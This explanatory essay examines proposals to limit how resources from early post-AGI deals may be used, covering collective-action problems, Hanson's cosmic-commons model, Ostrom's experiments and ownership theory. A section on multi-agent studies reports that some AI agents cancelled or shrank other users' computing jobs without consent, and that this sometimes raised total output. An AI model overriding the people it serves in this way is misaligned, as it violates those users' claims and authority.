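# Limits on how resources gained through early deals may be used

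## Early deals over future resources and the proposal to limit their use

An early deal is an agreement about future resources made before advanced AI transforms the economy, or soon after the change begins, when no party knows how things will turn out. The parties could be states, companies, private people or even AI systems. Most of the resources do not yet exist in usable form. They include the output of a far larger economy, the minerals in asteroids, the energy of the Sun and eventually other stars. Because people might sign away a lot before they understand what it is worth, those who favour such deals have also suggested safeguards. Two of these concern what owners may do with the resources.

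The issue is urgent because there may be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and other progress so much that decades of change happen in a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a century's worth of technological progress in one decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. They point out that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI's share of research effort rivals the human share, the total grows much faster. Robots that build more robots could then expand industry at a similar pace. At some point it would be worthwhile to expand beyond the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

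One country or company might get far enough ahead in this period to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. The obvious route is military superiority. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores a nonmilitary route, in which a country with more than half of world output keeps its technology from spreading and outgrows everyone else, or reaches the resources of space first. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could do this, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

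### Why bargain before anyone knows the outcome

A householder and an insurer can both gain from a contract against lightning, but only if they sign it before lightning strikes. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same logic to the intelligence explosion. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Moorhouse argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared ignorance and become impossible once that ignorance ends, while accepting much of the common view that society should put off momentous agreements until it has had time to reflect.

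Deals over property that the law does not yet recognise can be straightforward. Early in the twentieth century nobody could own part of the radio spectrum, and people laughed at the first serious proposal to auction it. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions. Before the auctions, a mobile-phone start-up and an established carrier could have bet on whether they would happen, with the start-up collecting if they did. Moorhouse is not sure that anyone made such a bet.

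He sorts early deals by what the parties are unsure about. If they do not know who will come out ahead, they can trade over relative shares. For example, the United States and China could agree now on a fixed division of future resources.

If they do not know how big the total will be, they can trade over that instead. Suppose Annie and Bob are equally likely to own 100 units of resources each, if the world becomes very rich (perhaps because governments auction off stars and sunlight), or 10 units each, if it does not. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob cares much more about his first units than his last. So Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich world, and she promises him 8 in the poor one. Her average holding rises from 55 to 66. His falls to 44, but he is better off by his own values, because the guaranteed amount he would accept in place of his gamble rises from 31.6 units to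 35.5.

The last kind of deal depends on the answer to a moral question. Ava and Ben each hold 50 units, and both see a 10% chance that long reflection will show that totalism is right. Totalism is roughly the view that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. Ava thinks each unit would do 100 times as much good in that case, while Ben has no strong moral view. He sells her all 50 of the units he would hold if totalism is right, in exchange for 6 of the units she would hold if it is not. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's expected moral impact, on her own scale, rises from 545 to about 1,040. Someone must eventually decide the question, and Moorhouse suggests a future AI model that they both trust, with the wording of the question agreed in advance.

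Ava wants the units because of what she plans to do with them, but the deal gives her only ownership. It does not require her to spend any of them on totalist ends.

### The United States and China: a worked example

Moorhouse gives most attention to the deal between great powers. In his example, two countries each hold 10 units today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both governments know this and consider each country equally likely to gain the advantage.

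He assumes that each government cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings, and represents this with logarithmic utility, u(r) = log10(r). Going from 10 units to 100 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A government would therefore value the two equally, which makes 100 units the gamble's "certainty equivalent". An even split gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times the certainty equivalent.

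The case for sharing in this example depends almost entirely on valuing resources logarithmically. The gamble gives each side 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the even split, so a government that valued every unit equally would have no reason to sign. Elsewhere in the paper Moorhouse uses the square root, which implies milder risk aversion. In this example, it would make the gamble worth about 2,550 guaranteed units to each side. Sharing would still be better, but the gain would be about half as large. Neither formula is evidence that the leaders of a great power would really prefer half of everything to a coin toss for all of it, because both assume that preference. MacAskill and Moorhouse had made the same assumption informally a year earlier, writing that both countries would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources above a 20% chance of the whole.

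Now let the odds vary. If p is the chance that the United States wins, it will refuse anything below 10^(4p) units, and China will refuse anything below 10^(4(1−p)). Whatever remains is the surplus that a deal creates:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
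| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

The surplus shrinks because the favourite is now almost certain to win. A government with a 99% chance of 10,000 units will not give up much for a guarantee. The underdog would now accept almost nothing, but it needed only 100 units at even odds, so its lower demand adds little to the surplus. Some deal remains possible at any odds short of certainty, and an even split suits both sides as long as the American chance is between about 8% and 92%.

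Moorhouse assumes that the two governments agree on the odds, but under the formula they can still reach a deal if both are fairly overconfident. If each privately rates its own chance at 90%, each will demand 3,981 units, so 5,000 apiece still satisfies both. At 95% each, they would together demand more than 12,600 units when only 10,000 are available, so no deal would be possible.

Delay also reduces the expected surplus. Suppose that p is 0.8 today and that the coming year's news will move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today and will be either 9,353 or 6,016 next year, an average of 7,685. Moorhouse proves that, in general, the surplus can only fall on average, because the curve S(p) bends downward everywhere and a rational forecaster cannot expect their own estimate to drift in a known direction. The stronger side may still prefer to hold out for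 better terms, but because waiting reduces the expected surplus, the weaker side can offer it enough to sign now and still do better than by waiting.

All of this assumes that the winner will keep its promise once it no longer has to, which would require a means of enforcement that nobody has yet developed. It also ignores how the resources are used. In the formula, China's 5,000 units are worth the same to China whether the Americans spend theirs on cities or on missiles.

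### Safeguards against bad bargains

Moorhouse's main worry about his own proposal is that people will decide too early. He is concerned about people who later see that their reasoning was poor from the start, not those who simply lose a bet, since both parties to a bet know that one of them will lose. By the time people see their mistake, they may no longer be able to earn back what they gave away by working. His cautionary case is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people, who were living through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes.

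One safeguard would let people enter a deal only if they could show that they understood the stakes and the terms. Some societies set similar conditions of understanding and consent for organ donation or euthanasia. Moorhouse concedes that people would disagree about how much understanding to require.

Another option is to give courts wider power to void deals afterwards. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress, mistake or unconscionability (terms so one-sided that a court will not uphold them), but poor judgement alone is not enough. For early deals, Moorhouse would consider much broader grounds, provided that judges could distinguish a real mistake at signing from later regret about the result. The parties could also include a clause that ends the deal if a future AI model they have agreed on finds it ill-conceived.

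He thinks a cap may be more robust than either. Society could limit the fraction of future resources that any one person may own, or the fraction of their own claim that each person may trade. If people could trade at most, say, 10% of their eventual claim, they could lose no more than that in a foolish deal.

Limits on use come last, and Moorhouse gives them two sentences.

### The two proposals about use

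Moorhouse proposes a use restriction, a rule that forbids certain uses of a resource whoever owns it. The rule would apply to the resources that come out of a deal, not to the deal itself, and would aim to prevent outcomes that are "collectively harmful even if individually preferred". His two examples, building weapons and "causing what others view as major harms or wrongs", are quite different. If every owner builds weapons, all of them may end up worse off. A use that others consider a grave wrong may suit its owner and leave the other owners' holdings untouched, in which case the objection rests on what is done to the victims or on the moral views of onlookers.

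The other sentence proposes that early deals be ownership-only. They would settle who gets which resources but would be "not allowed to extend to plans about how to use those resources". This restricts what the people drafting the contract can include, so later owners could use their resources as they choose. The United States and China could agree on 5,000 units each, but they could not use the same agreement to require that a tenth of each share go to nature reserves. One attraction is that people who know more would decide how to use the resources.

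Taken alone, an ownership-only deal loosens restrictions on use, because an owner whose deal does not mention use may build whatever the general law allows, including weapons. Yet Moorhouse links the sentences with "In fact", as though the ownership-only deal took the use restriction one step further. A treaty that both divided resources and banned weapons would also contain a term about use, so on a strict reading it would break the ownership-only rule. The two proposals are compatible if the ban comes from outside the deal, through general law or a separate arms treaty, or if the word "plans" covers positive commitments but not prohibitions. Moorhouse does not say which he means. A strict rule would also rule out some bargains he considers elsewhere in the paper, where he suggests that if a public body ends up administering future resources, people could still trade votes or political support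 over how it uses them.

The tests, the voiding rules and most of the caps protect the parties to a deal from their own mistakes, though a cap on what anyone may own also limits the concentration of power. The use restriction protects the other owners and everyone outside the deal, so it would bind even a wise owner who had struck a fair bargain with full understanding. This gives it a bigger role than its place at the end of the list suggests. The basic case for early deals, as Moorhouse states it, is that all parties improve their prospects and nobody else is hurt. Tests and caps do little to ensure that nobody else is hurt, because that depends largely on what the new owners do.

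An ownership-only deal is closer in purpose to the other safeguards. Like a cap, it limits what people can commit before they are ready, but it holds back a type of decision rather than a quantity.

Governments can limit how resources are used without dividing them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open talks on "super intelligence". Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The agreement Bessent described limits how armed forces use AI but does not address who will own what.

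Moorhouse leaves nearly all the details of his two proposals open, including who would write the list of forbidden uses, whose moral views would count and how long the limits would last. When he lists the guardrails again in his conclusion, he includes accreditation, caps, voiding and floors on possible losses, but not limits on use. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, also omits these limits. The nearest earlier suggestion comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who proposed in 2025 that international rules might ban the ownership or use of space resources outright, or require United Nations approval first, perhaps starting only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. These rules would apply to everyone, whether or not they had made a deal.

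Forethought and finm (2026), in *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, posted the summary for discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the commenters mostly argued about things other than restrictions on harmful use. Michael Dickens thought that if the United States and China were ready to cooperate over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they should agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. Owen Cotton-Barratt wondered whether the parties could agree only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to interpret them. The commenter OscarD came closest to the subject, warning that two separate powers spreading into space might fight, threaten each other or compete by "burning the cosmic commons", that is, wasting resources that nobody yet owns. But OscarD's remedy was for both countries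 to jointly build a single superintelligence that would coordinate the use of everything, which would leave no separate owners to whom a use restriction could apply.

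## Uses that each owner prefers and that harm everyone together

As long as future resources have separate owners, a restriction on their use needs a test for which uses to forbid. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse gives examples of collectively harmful uses but does not define the term. Under a workable definition, a use is collectively harmful if its owner prefers it, given what everyone else is doing, and it either harms people outside the deal or leaves all the owners worse off when they all choose it than when none of them does.

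In the clearest version of the owners' branch, each owner i gets more from the harmful use H than from restraint R whatever the others do, and yet

u_i(everyone chooses H) < u_i(everyone chooses R).

This definition excludes uses that are merely unwise. An owner who turns a star into a monument to himself and regrets it a century later has made a mistake, but no one else is worse off, and he would have chosen differently if he had known more. An owner whose use is collectively harmful may already know everything relevant and be right that stopping alone would leave him worse off.

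The difference matters for ownership-only deals, whose main attraction is that wiser people will choose the uses later. Wiser owners should build fewer monuments that they come to regret. But wisdom does not change an owner's incentives when rivals will continue a harmful use whatever that owner does, although wiser owners may be better at negotiating an end to it.

### Four cases

Collective failures over the use of resources take at least four forms, and a ban has a different effect on each. The last form in the table harms nobody, so it falls outside the definition, but people easily confuse it with the others.

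| Case | Who loses | Example | What a ban would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual harm | The owners, through each other's actions | Rival lobbying campaigns that cancel out | End the loss, if all obey |
| Depletion | Everyone who draws on a shared stock | Overfishing | Help, though a quota often fits better |
| Harm to outsiders | People with no part in the deal | Factory fumes that cross a border | End the loss, but the owners have little reason to propose it |
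| Missed common benefit | Nobody loses anything, but all go without a gain | Poverty relief that everyone wants and nobody funds | Nothing, unless contributions follow |

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of mutual harm. Police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

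Property owners can face the same problem. Suppose two of them hold 10 units each, and either can spend 3 on lobbying the government for favours. If only one lobbies, the government moves 5 units from the other to the lobbyist, who ends up with 12 against 5. If both lobby, their efforts cancel out and each has 7. Each owner does better by lobbying, whether the other abstains (12 instead of 10) or lobbies (7 instead of 5). So both lobby and end up 3 units poorer than they would under a ban that both obeyed. Buying weapons can follow the same pattern, with much larger potential losses.

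Some situations look like a prisoner's dilemma but are easier to escape, because each owner would hold back if sure that the others would too. Such owners mainly need reassurance, which inspections might provide, whereas owners in a true prisoner's dilemma will cheat even on a partner they trust. Which situation people are in depends partly on what they care about. EconPort's *Experimental tests of the indirect evolutionary approach* describes a single anonymous round of the dilemma, played for money, after which 136 subjects ranked the possible outcomes. Although exploiting a cooperative partner paid substantially more, 40% preferred mutual cooperation and another 27% were indifferent between the two. No money was at stake in the ranking, so these figures may overstate how cooperative the subjects were. Still, they suggest that people's preferences can't be inferred from monetary payoffs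 alone.

Depletion involves the same temptation, but the harm comes from running down a stock that everyone draws on. People deplete the stock by taking too much, whereas they miss a common benefit by giving too little. For this reason, *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) treats overuse and free riding (benefiting from what others contribute without contributing) as distinct social dilemmas.

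Owners may all favour a use that harms outsiders, and in that case better cooperation among the owners makes the harm worse. For example, two sellers who agree to fix prices escape a prisoner's dilemma between themselves, but their customers pay more. Protection therefore has to come from the outsiders themselves, from a government that answers to them, or from owners who care about them. Injury, theft and pollution are clear cases of such harm, but it is much more controversial whether an onlooker's moral objection is enough.

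### Why the case for early deals depends on later use

Moorhouse's conditions for a good deal are that the parties gain and that nobody else is hurt. Even if the resources are divided fairly, the way they are later used can cause both conditions to fail.

The condition about the parties is fairly robust in his example of the United States and China, which assumes logarithmic utility. Each country could waste 4,900 of its 5,000 units on competing with the other and still do as well as by gambling for everything. With square-root utility, wasting half of their shares would leave both countries worse off than if they had never signed.

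People outside the two countries have no such protection, because the formula does not include them. Suppose the two governments divide everything evenly, with full understanding and no coercion, and then both build industries whose waste ruins a third country. The division is fair and signing the deal hurts nobody, but the way the owners use their shares harms people outside the deal.

A defender of early deals can reasonably reply that a deal should be compared with what would have happened without it, and that a single victorious power might have ruined the third country just as thoroughly. Later harm counts against a deal only to the extent that the deal makes it more likely or more severe.

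A deal between great powers may well create the conditions for mutual harm and depletion. Both problems require at least two owners, since a sole winner has nobody to race against. The deal is meant to keep a second power in existence, so it also preserves the rivalry in which both could waste what they have. This doesn't justify letting one country take everything, because a dictator could do great harm without any rival. But people who want power shared need some answer to the dilemmas that sharing creates.

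### Hanson's race to the frontier

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes a common-pool resource as one where each person's use leaves less for others and keeping people out is costly. Fisheries and irrigation systems are familiar examples. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, adds mineral-rich asteroids and the ice in permanently dark lunar craters. He excludes sunlight on the grounds that anyone can use it without leaving less for others, but that is true only while each user collects little of it. Moorhouse imagines permits to capture fractions of the Sun's energy, and at that scale one owner's collectors could shade another's.

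Dividing a common pool among owners is one way to protect it, because an owner who suffers the whole loss from waste has a reason to avoid it. An early deal over asteroids or stars might therefore prevent depletion, if the people who arrived later respected the titles. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a frontier where settlers do not respect such titles. The paper mainly tries to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but its model also describes a possible future for humanity's descendants.

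In the model, small craft called seeds travel between "oases", such as stars. A seed that reaches an empty oasis claims it, builds a colony, gathers resources for a while and then launches more seeds. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found, before allowing for oases that others have already taken, is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it has gathered (after paying for launch facilities), C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. A colony with 1,000 units, seeds that cost 10 each and a survival rate of one in 20 would launch 100 seeds and found five colonies.

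Suppose some colonists at the frontier are multiplying fivefold in this way. Others could leave home sooner, or build faster seeds that take more resources, and found only two colonies each. They would pull ahead and claim the next oases first. A still faster group could then overtake them, and the process would stop only when nobody could go any faster without dying out. By then, the frontier colonists would have put into speed everything they could have used to grow or live well. Hanson derives that, at this point, an average of one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to found a new colony.

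Some of the resources go into tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is constant for each unit of distance, a million seeds that are twice as good at penetrating dust and radiation are worth a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists at the front would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each better seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In the model, colonists consume resources that support rapid growth and skip those that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's light. The loss is what people could have built with the consumed resources.

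Colonists who prefer to stay and build lasting civilisations can do so, but their descendants will not be at the frontier. Over many generations, the frontier fills with people who want to do whatever keeps them there. This differs from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because nobody has to change their mind. A use restriction would therefore have to bind owners who might no longer share the values of those who agreed to it.

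The result also depends on Hanson's assumption that the first to land at an oasis gets to keep it. He thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In a mailing-list exchange with Wei Dai some months before the paper's date, titled *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson pointed out that effective property rights would slow the expansion. Anyone who slipped ahead would then be very hard to catch, because the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai had suggested that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. An early deal that gave each country half of the galaxy would face this enforcement problem along the whole frontier.

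Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. If they coordinate well, natural selection affects the outcome much less. An early agreement to limit the speed of expansion could be one form of such coordination, though it would have to take effect before the fastest colonists were out of reach.

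The selection pressure may also not be so strong. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range expansion, which uses limited resources and passes through few generations. Selection needs many generations to reshape what colonists want. If the first probes flew directly to distant galaxies, the values of the people who launched them might last much longer. Hanson left property rights, other forms of coordination and attitudes to risk for future work. His paper makes a good case that an unregulated frontier could waste a great deal, but it does not estimate how likely that is.

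### Benefits that nobody provides alone

Owners can also miss large benefits without harming anybody. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want for moral reasons but nobody values enough to pay for alone, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. The term "moral public good" comes from Paul Christiano, but Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962. He observed that people might all be willing to pay for poverty relief, but only if assured that everyone else would too.

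In a toy case based on Forethought's, a million people each own one galaxy. Each owner places a value of 1 on private use of their own galaxy, 0 on other people's private use, and 0.001 on every galaxy that anyone gives to a shared good. The shared good might be a civilisation of happy people, which everyone is at least slightly glad exists.

| Owners who give | Value to each owner who keeps their galaxy | Value to each owner who gives |
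|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,001 | 2.001 | 1.001 |
| 999,999 | 1,000.999 | 999.999 |
| All 1,000,000 | – | 1,000 |

If everyone gives, everyone is a thousand times better off by their own values than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, each owner who gives loses 0.999 (the 1 they give up minus the 0.001 they get back), so without coordination nobody gives. If 1,001 owners agreed to give, each would do slightly better than if they all kept their galaxies, but the 998,999 owners who stayed out would do better still.

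The incentives are those of a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. In the lobbying example, a lobbyist who stops spares the rival a loss, but here a galaxy owner who gives up private use and leaves the galaxy empty loses a payoff of 1 and benefits nobody.

Prohibition is much better suited to preventing harms than to producing a shared good. Suppose a law banned the most popular private use of galaxies, worth 1 to each owner, and each owner's next favourite use was worth 0.9. Owners would switch to that use, and everyone would be 0.1 worse off, with nothing added to the shared good. A government could ban every private use, but that would amount to a 100% tax. Owners would then give their galaxies to the shared good rather than leave them empty, as long as giving took almost no effort.

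Forethought considers taxation the most reliable solution, and favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. Voluntary contracts can fail because each person does best by staying out while others sign. Very advanced AI could make contracts cheaper and promises more credible, but it could also create new ways to cheat. For example, people might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it.

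An ownership-only deal would exclude a promise by all the owners to contribute, which could secure the 1,000. The owners could still agree to contribute later, by contract or by voting for a tax. But by then they would know who owns what, and some of them may be powerful enough to refuse.

In a fuller example, Forethought imagines ten billion people with $10,000 each. They can spend it on basic needs, where each extra dollar helps less than the last, on private projects, or on the shared good. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on private projects. With full coordination, each dollar a person gives to the shared good brings a dollar from every other person, so each spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good. A dictator who owned all $100 trillion would spend $400 on basic needs and the rest on private projects, because nobody else would have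 money to match contributions to the shared good.

These results depend heavily on what people want. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If future owners behave the same way, coordination will not raise their contributions. Under some other assumptions, a single ruler would fund more shared goods than a coordinated population, because one person's private desires take fewer resources to satisfy than those of billions.

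People might also pool their resources for something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. They might instead prefer a project shared by a smaller group. In Forethought's example, nationalists who value a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a universal good do better by cooperating with one billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. Missed benefits are therefore a serious reason to want institutions that can collect contributions, but a poor reason to forbid more uses.

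### Laboratory commons

Political theorists have often assumed that people cannot keep promises of restraint unless an outsider enforces them. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in the laboratory by letting people who shared a resource talk to each other, punish each other, or do both.

Ostrom's 2002 review describes the design and results of this series of experiments. In every round, eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens, which they could invest in a common pool or in an outside activity with a fixed return. The pool's returns fell as total investment in it rose. The group would earn most by investing a total of 36 tokens in the pool. If each person maximised only their own earnings, they would invest 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and the group would get 39% of the best possible yield. Sessions lasted up to an hour and a half, and each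 person earned about $15 to $25.

When people had 25 tokens each and could not communicate, they did even worse than that prediction. The table shows the yields in this harder version of the game.

| What the group could do | Yield, as share of the best possible | Yield after the cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
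| Punish, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and punish, under rules from the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt punishment | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped even though promises were not binding and choices were anonymous. Players could also pay a fee to fine one another, but those who could not talk did this so often that the costs exceeded the gain. The best results came from groups that discussed a plan and then voted for their own system of fines, and people in these groups broke their agreements only 4% of the time. However, these results cover only groups that chose to adopt fines, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

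Talking helped people work out the best plan, and it also let them make promises, build trust and scold the group when someone cheated. Ostrom cites an experiment by Moir in which the subjects learned exactly which joint strategy would earn the most, but this changed their behaviour for only one round. For early deals, this suggests that waiting for owners to understand their situation better will not be enough.

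Later experiments give stronger support for talking than for punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a similar game in which the power to punish did not raise yields, whether or not people could also talk. Talking was much more effective. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) covers a study Ostrom helped run, in which people moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, and its headline gives the same ranking. The extra gain from fines in the table may therefore not hold in general.

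Cooperation is also harder when people have more temptation to cheat. In the version with 10 tokens each, repeated discussion raised the yield from 34% to 99%. With 25 tokens each, the yield reached only 73% and people cheated more. Ostrom compares the first version to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and the second to farmers using chainsaws. Owners after an intelligence explosion would have far more powerful tools than either, but nobody can predict from two endowments how people would behave with a million times as much.

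The experiments provide little evidence about rivalry between states. Ostrom limits her conclusions to small groups of similar people who know the results of their actions, whereas governments are unequal and keep secrets. The experimenters paid everyone what they had earned, and no player could seize another's tokens or remove them from the game. A decisive strategic advantage would let the winner do both. Groups in the experiments could also try again after a failed round, which countries might not be able to do.

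Far-future owners would be stranger still. They might be AI systems, or live so far apart that asking a question and getting an answer would take centuries, and if Hanson is right, selection could change their values. A session of an hour and a half can't test whether owners would keep a promise under those conditions.

### When each user has a separate AI agent

AI agents already manage shared resources for people with different goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

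In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In a typical scenario, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a language model produces) and jobs that would take 288 million. When one copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 served everyone, it achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams of separate agents achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they could not. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

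The separate teams also did worse in the other settings. When agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic and learned the facts about each patient over several calls, a single Opus 5 agent succeeded in 84.6% of cases and teams succeeded in 70.2%. When agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Most of this was not a prisoner's dilemma. Many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Others spent the budget on work they did not finish, or placed a group order before reading messages about it. In the clinic, letting Opus 5 agents message each other made things worse. The single agent also saw every request, so the comparison mixes the effects of conflicting interests with those of missing information.

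The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which was the closest thing to taking from others. Opus 5 never did this. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Overriding one owner may raise total output, so a rule against it protects people's claims but may reduce that total.

Groups of agents can also fail by using too little of a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups using a model named Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent saw a different number in its instructions, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same one. Sol agents made almost the same total number of requests for one of the options in both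 of these cases, so the gain came from how the requests were spread across groups, and forbidding a use would not have helped.

Some fairly simple changes helped the teams that Paliskara and colleagues studied. In the computing setting, they added an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others. This improved results at every team size, and when that agent was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Separate owners can therefore keep separate agents and still coordinate well if they accept a common procedure. But in these tests the researchers chose the procedure and decided what counted as success, and they warn that systems that arise on their own may have no agent directing the others. Two rival governments would first have to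 agree on who should direct their agents and what counts as value.

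## Owning a resource and deciding its use

Rival owners who cannot agree on a common procedure can still act, because each decides what happens to their own resources. Moorhouse's ownership-only proposal relies on this. Whether a deal can settle ownership and leave use open depends on what an owner acquires.

### What an owner acquires

Lawyers often describe ownership as a set of separable rights and duties. The best-known list is in Tony Honoré's essay *Ownership* (1961). On Honoré's account, an owner in a mature legal system may possess a thing, use it, decide who else may use it, take the income from it, and sell or destroy it. The state may not simply confiscate it. The owner can leave it to heirs, the ownership has no end date, and any right lent to someone else returns to the owner when the loan ends. But creditors can take the thing to cover the owner's debts, and the owner must not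 use it to harm other people or let anyone else do so.

Different people can hold these rights over the same thing. A tenant lives in a flat while the landlord collects the rent, and Honoré did not think that someone needed all eleven items to count as an owner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "bundle theory", which treats property as whatever set of entitlements the law grants, and a rival view on which ownership has a core meaning that includes the right to use the thing. If the bundle theory is right, an early deal could give one country the income from an asteroid and another the power to decide how to mine it, and it would be hard to say whether that deal concerned ownership or use. On the rival view, a country that received an asteroid with no right to use it would barely own it. So a rule that limits deals to ownership has to specify which rights it covers.

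Honoré's ban on harmful use matters even more for early deals. A contract to sell a car need not forbid the buyer to run people down with it, because the law already does. Likewise, if two citizens made a deal that settled only who owns a resource, their country's legal limits on harm would still apply. Two great powers dividing the solar system have no government above them to set such limits, so a deal that settled only ownership would leave far more uses open.

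### Who decides what a contract leaves out

No contract can cover every possible use of a resource. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, build a theory of ownership on this fact. They distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights, or residual control. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the publisher then learns that a second run would be profitable, but the contract makes no provision for one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

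Suppose the second run is worth 100 to the publisher and costs 40 in labour and paper. If the printer owns the press, the two sides have a gain of 60 to divide, and an equal split means the publisher pays 70. If the publisher owns the press and can hire someone to run it for 40, the publisher keeps the whole 60. The books get printed in both cases. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know the same facts and can renegotiate at no cost. Under those assumptions, ownership affects who gains but not whether the later use is efficient.

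Ownership also affects what people do before they bargain. In the formal model, two managers sign a contract, and then each invests effort or money in the relationship. The owner of each firm's assets then chooses the uses that the contract could not specify, and the two managers can renegotiate. A manager who expects the other side to capture much of the gain has less reason to invest. Hart explains in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that this is why it is sometimes more efficient for one owner to hold all the residual control and sometimes more efficient to split it among several.

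An early deal that divides resources without mentioning their use therefore lets the owners decide it. If the United States and China agree only that each gets 5,000 units, the American government, or anyone it later transfers its share to, has the final say over how half of all the resources are used. Each owner may start building the next day, without waiting for wiser people to consider the question.

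One objection is that an owner may have residual control in law but not in practice. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises the theory for assuming that these rights are perfectly enforced. When it is costly to measure and police what people do with an asset, others can capture parts of it. Distant resources would be an extreme case. A government that owned a star a thousand light years away would have only as much control as the colonists there allowed, and in Hanson's model of the frontier they would have little reason to allow any.

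### Laws, conditions and promises

A limit on an owner can come from general law, a condition attached to the title, or a personal promise. These kinds of limit differ most when the resource passes to a new owner.

| Type of limit | Who must obey it | After a sale | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law, such as a pollution statute | Everyone in the territory | The buyer must obey it too | The legislature |
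| Condition on the title, such as a covenant against building | Whoever owns the resource | The limit passes to the buyer | Whoever benefits from it, or sometimes a court |
| Personal promise | The person who made it | The buyer is free, unless they promise too | The person who received it |

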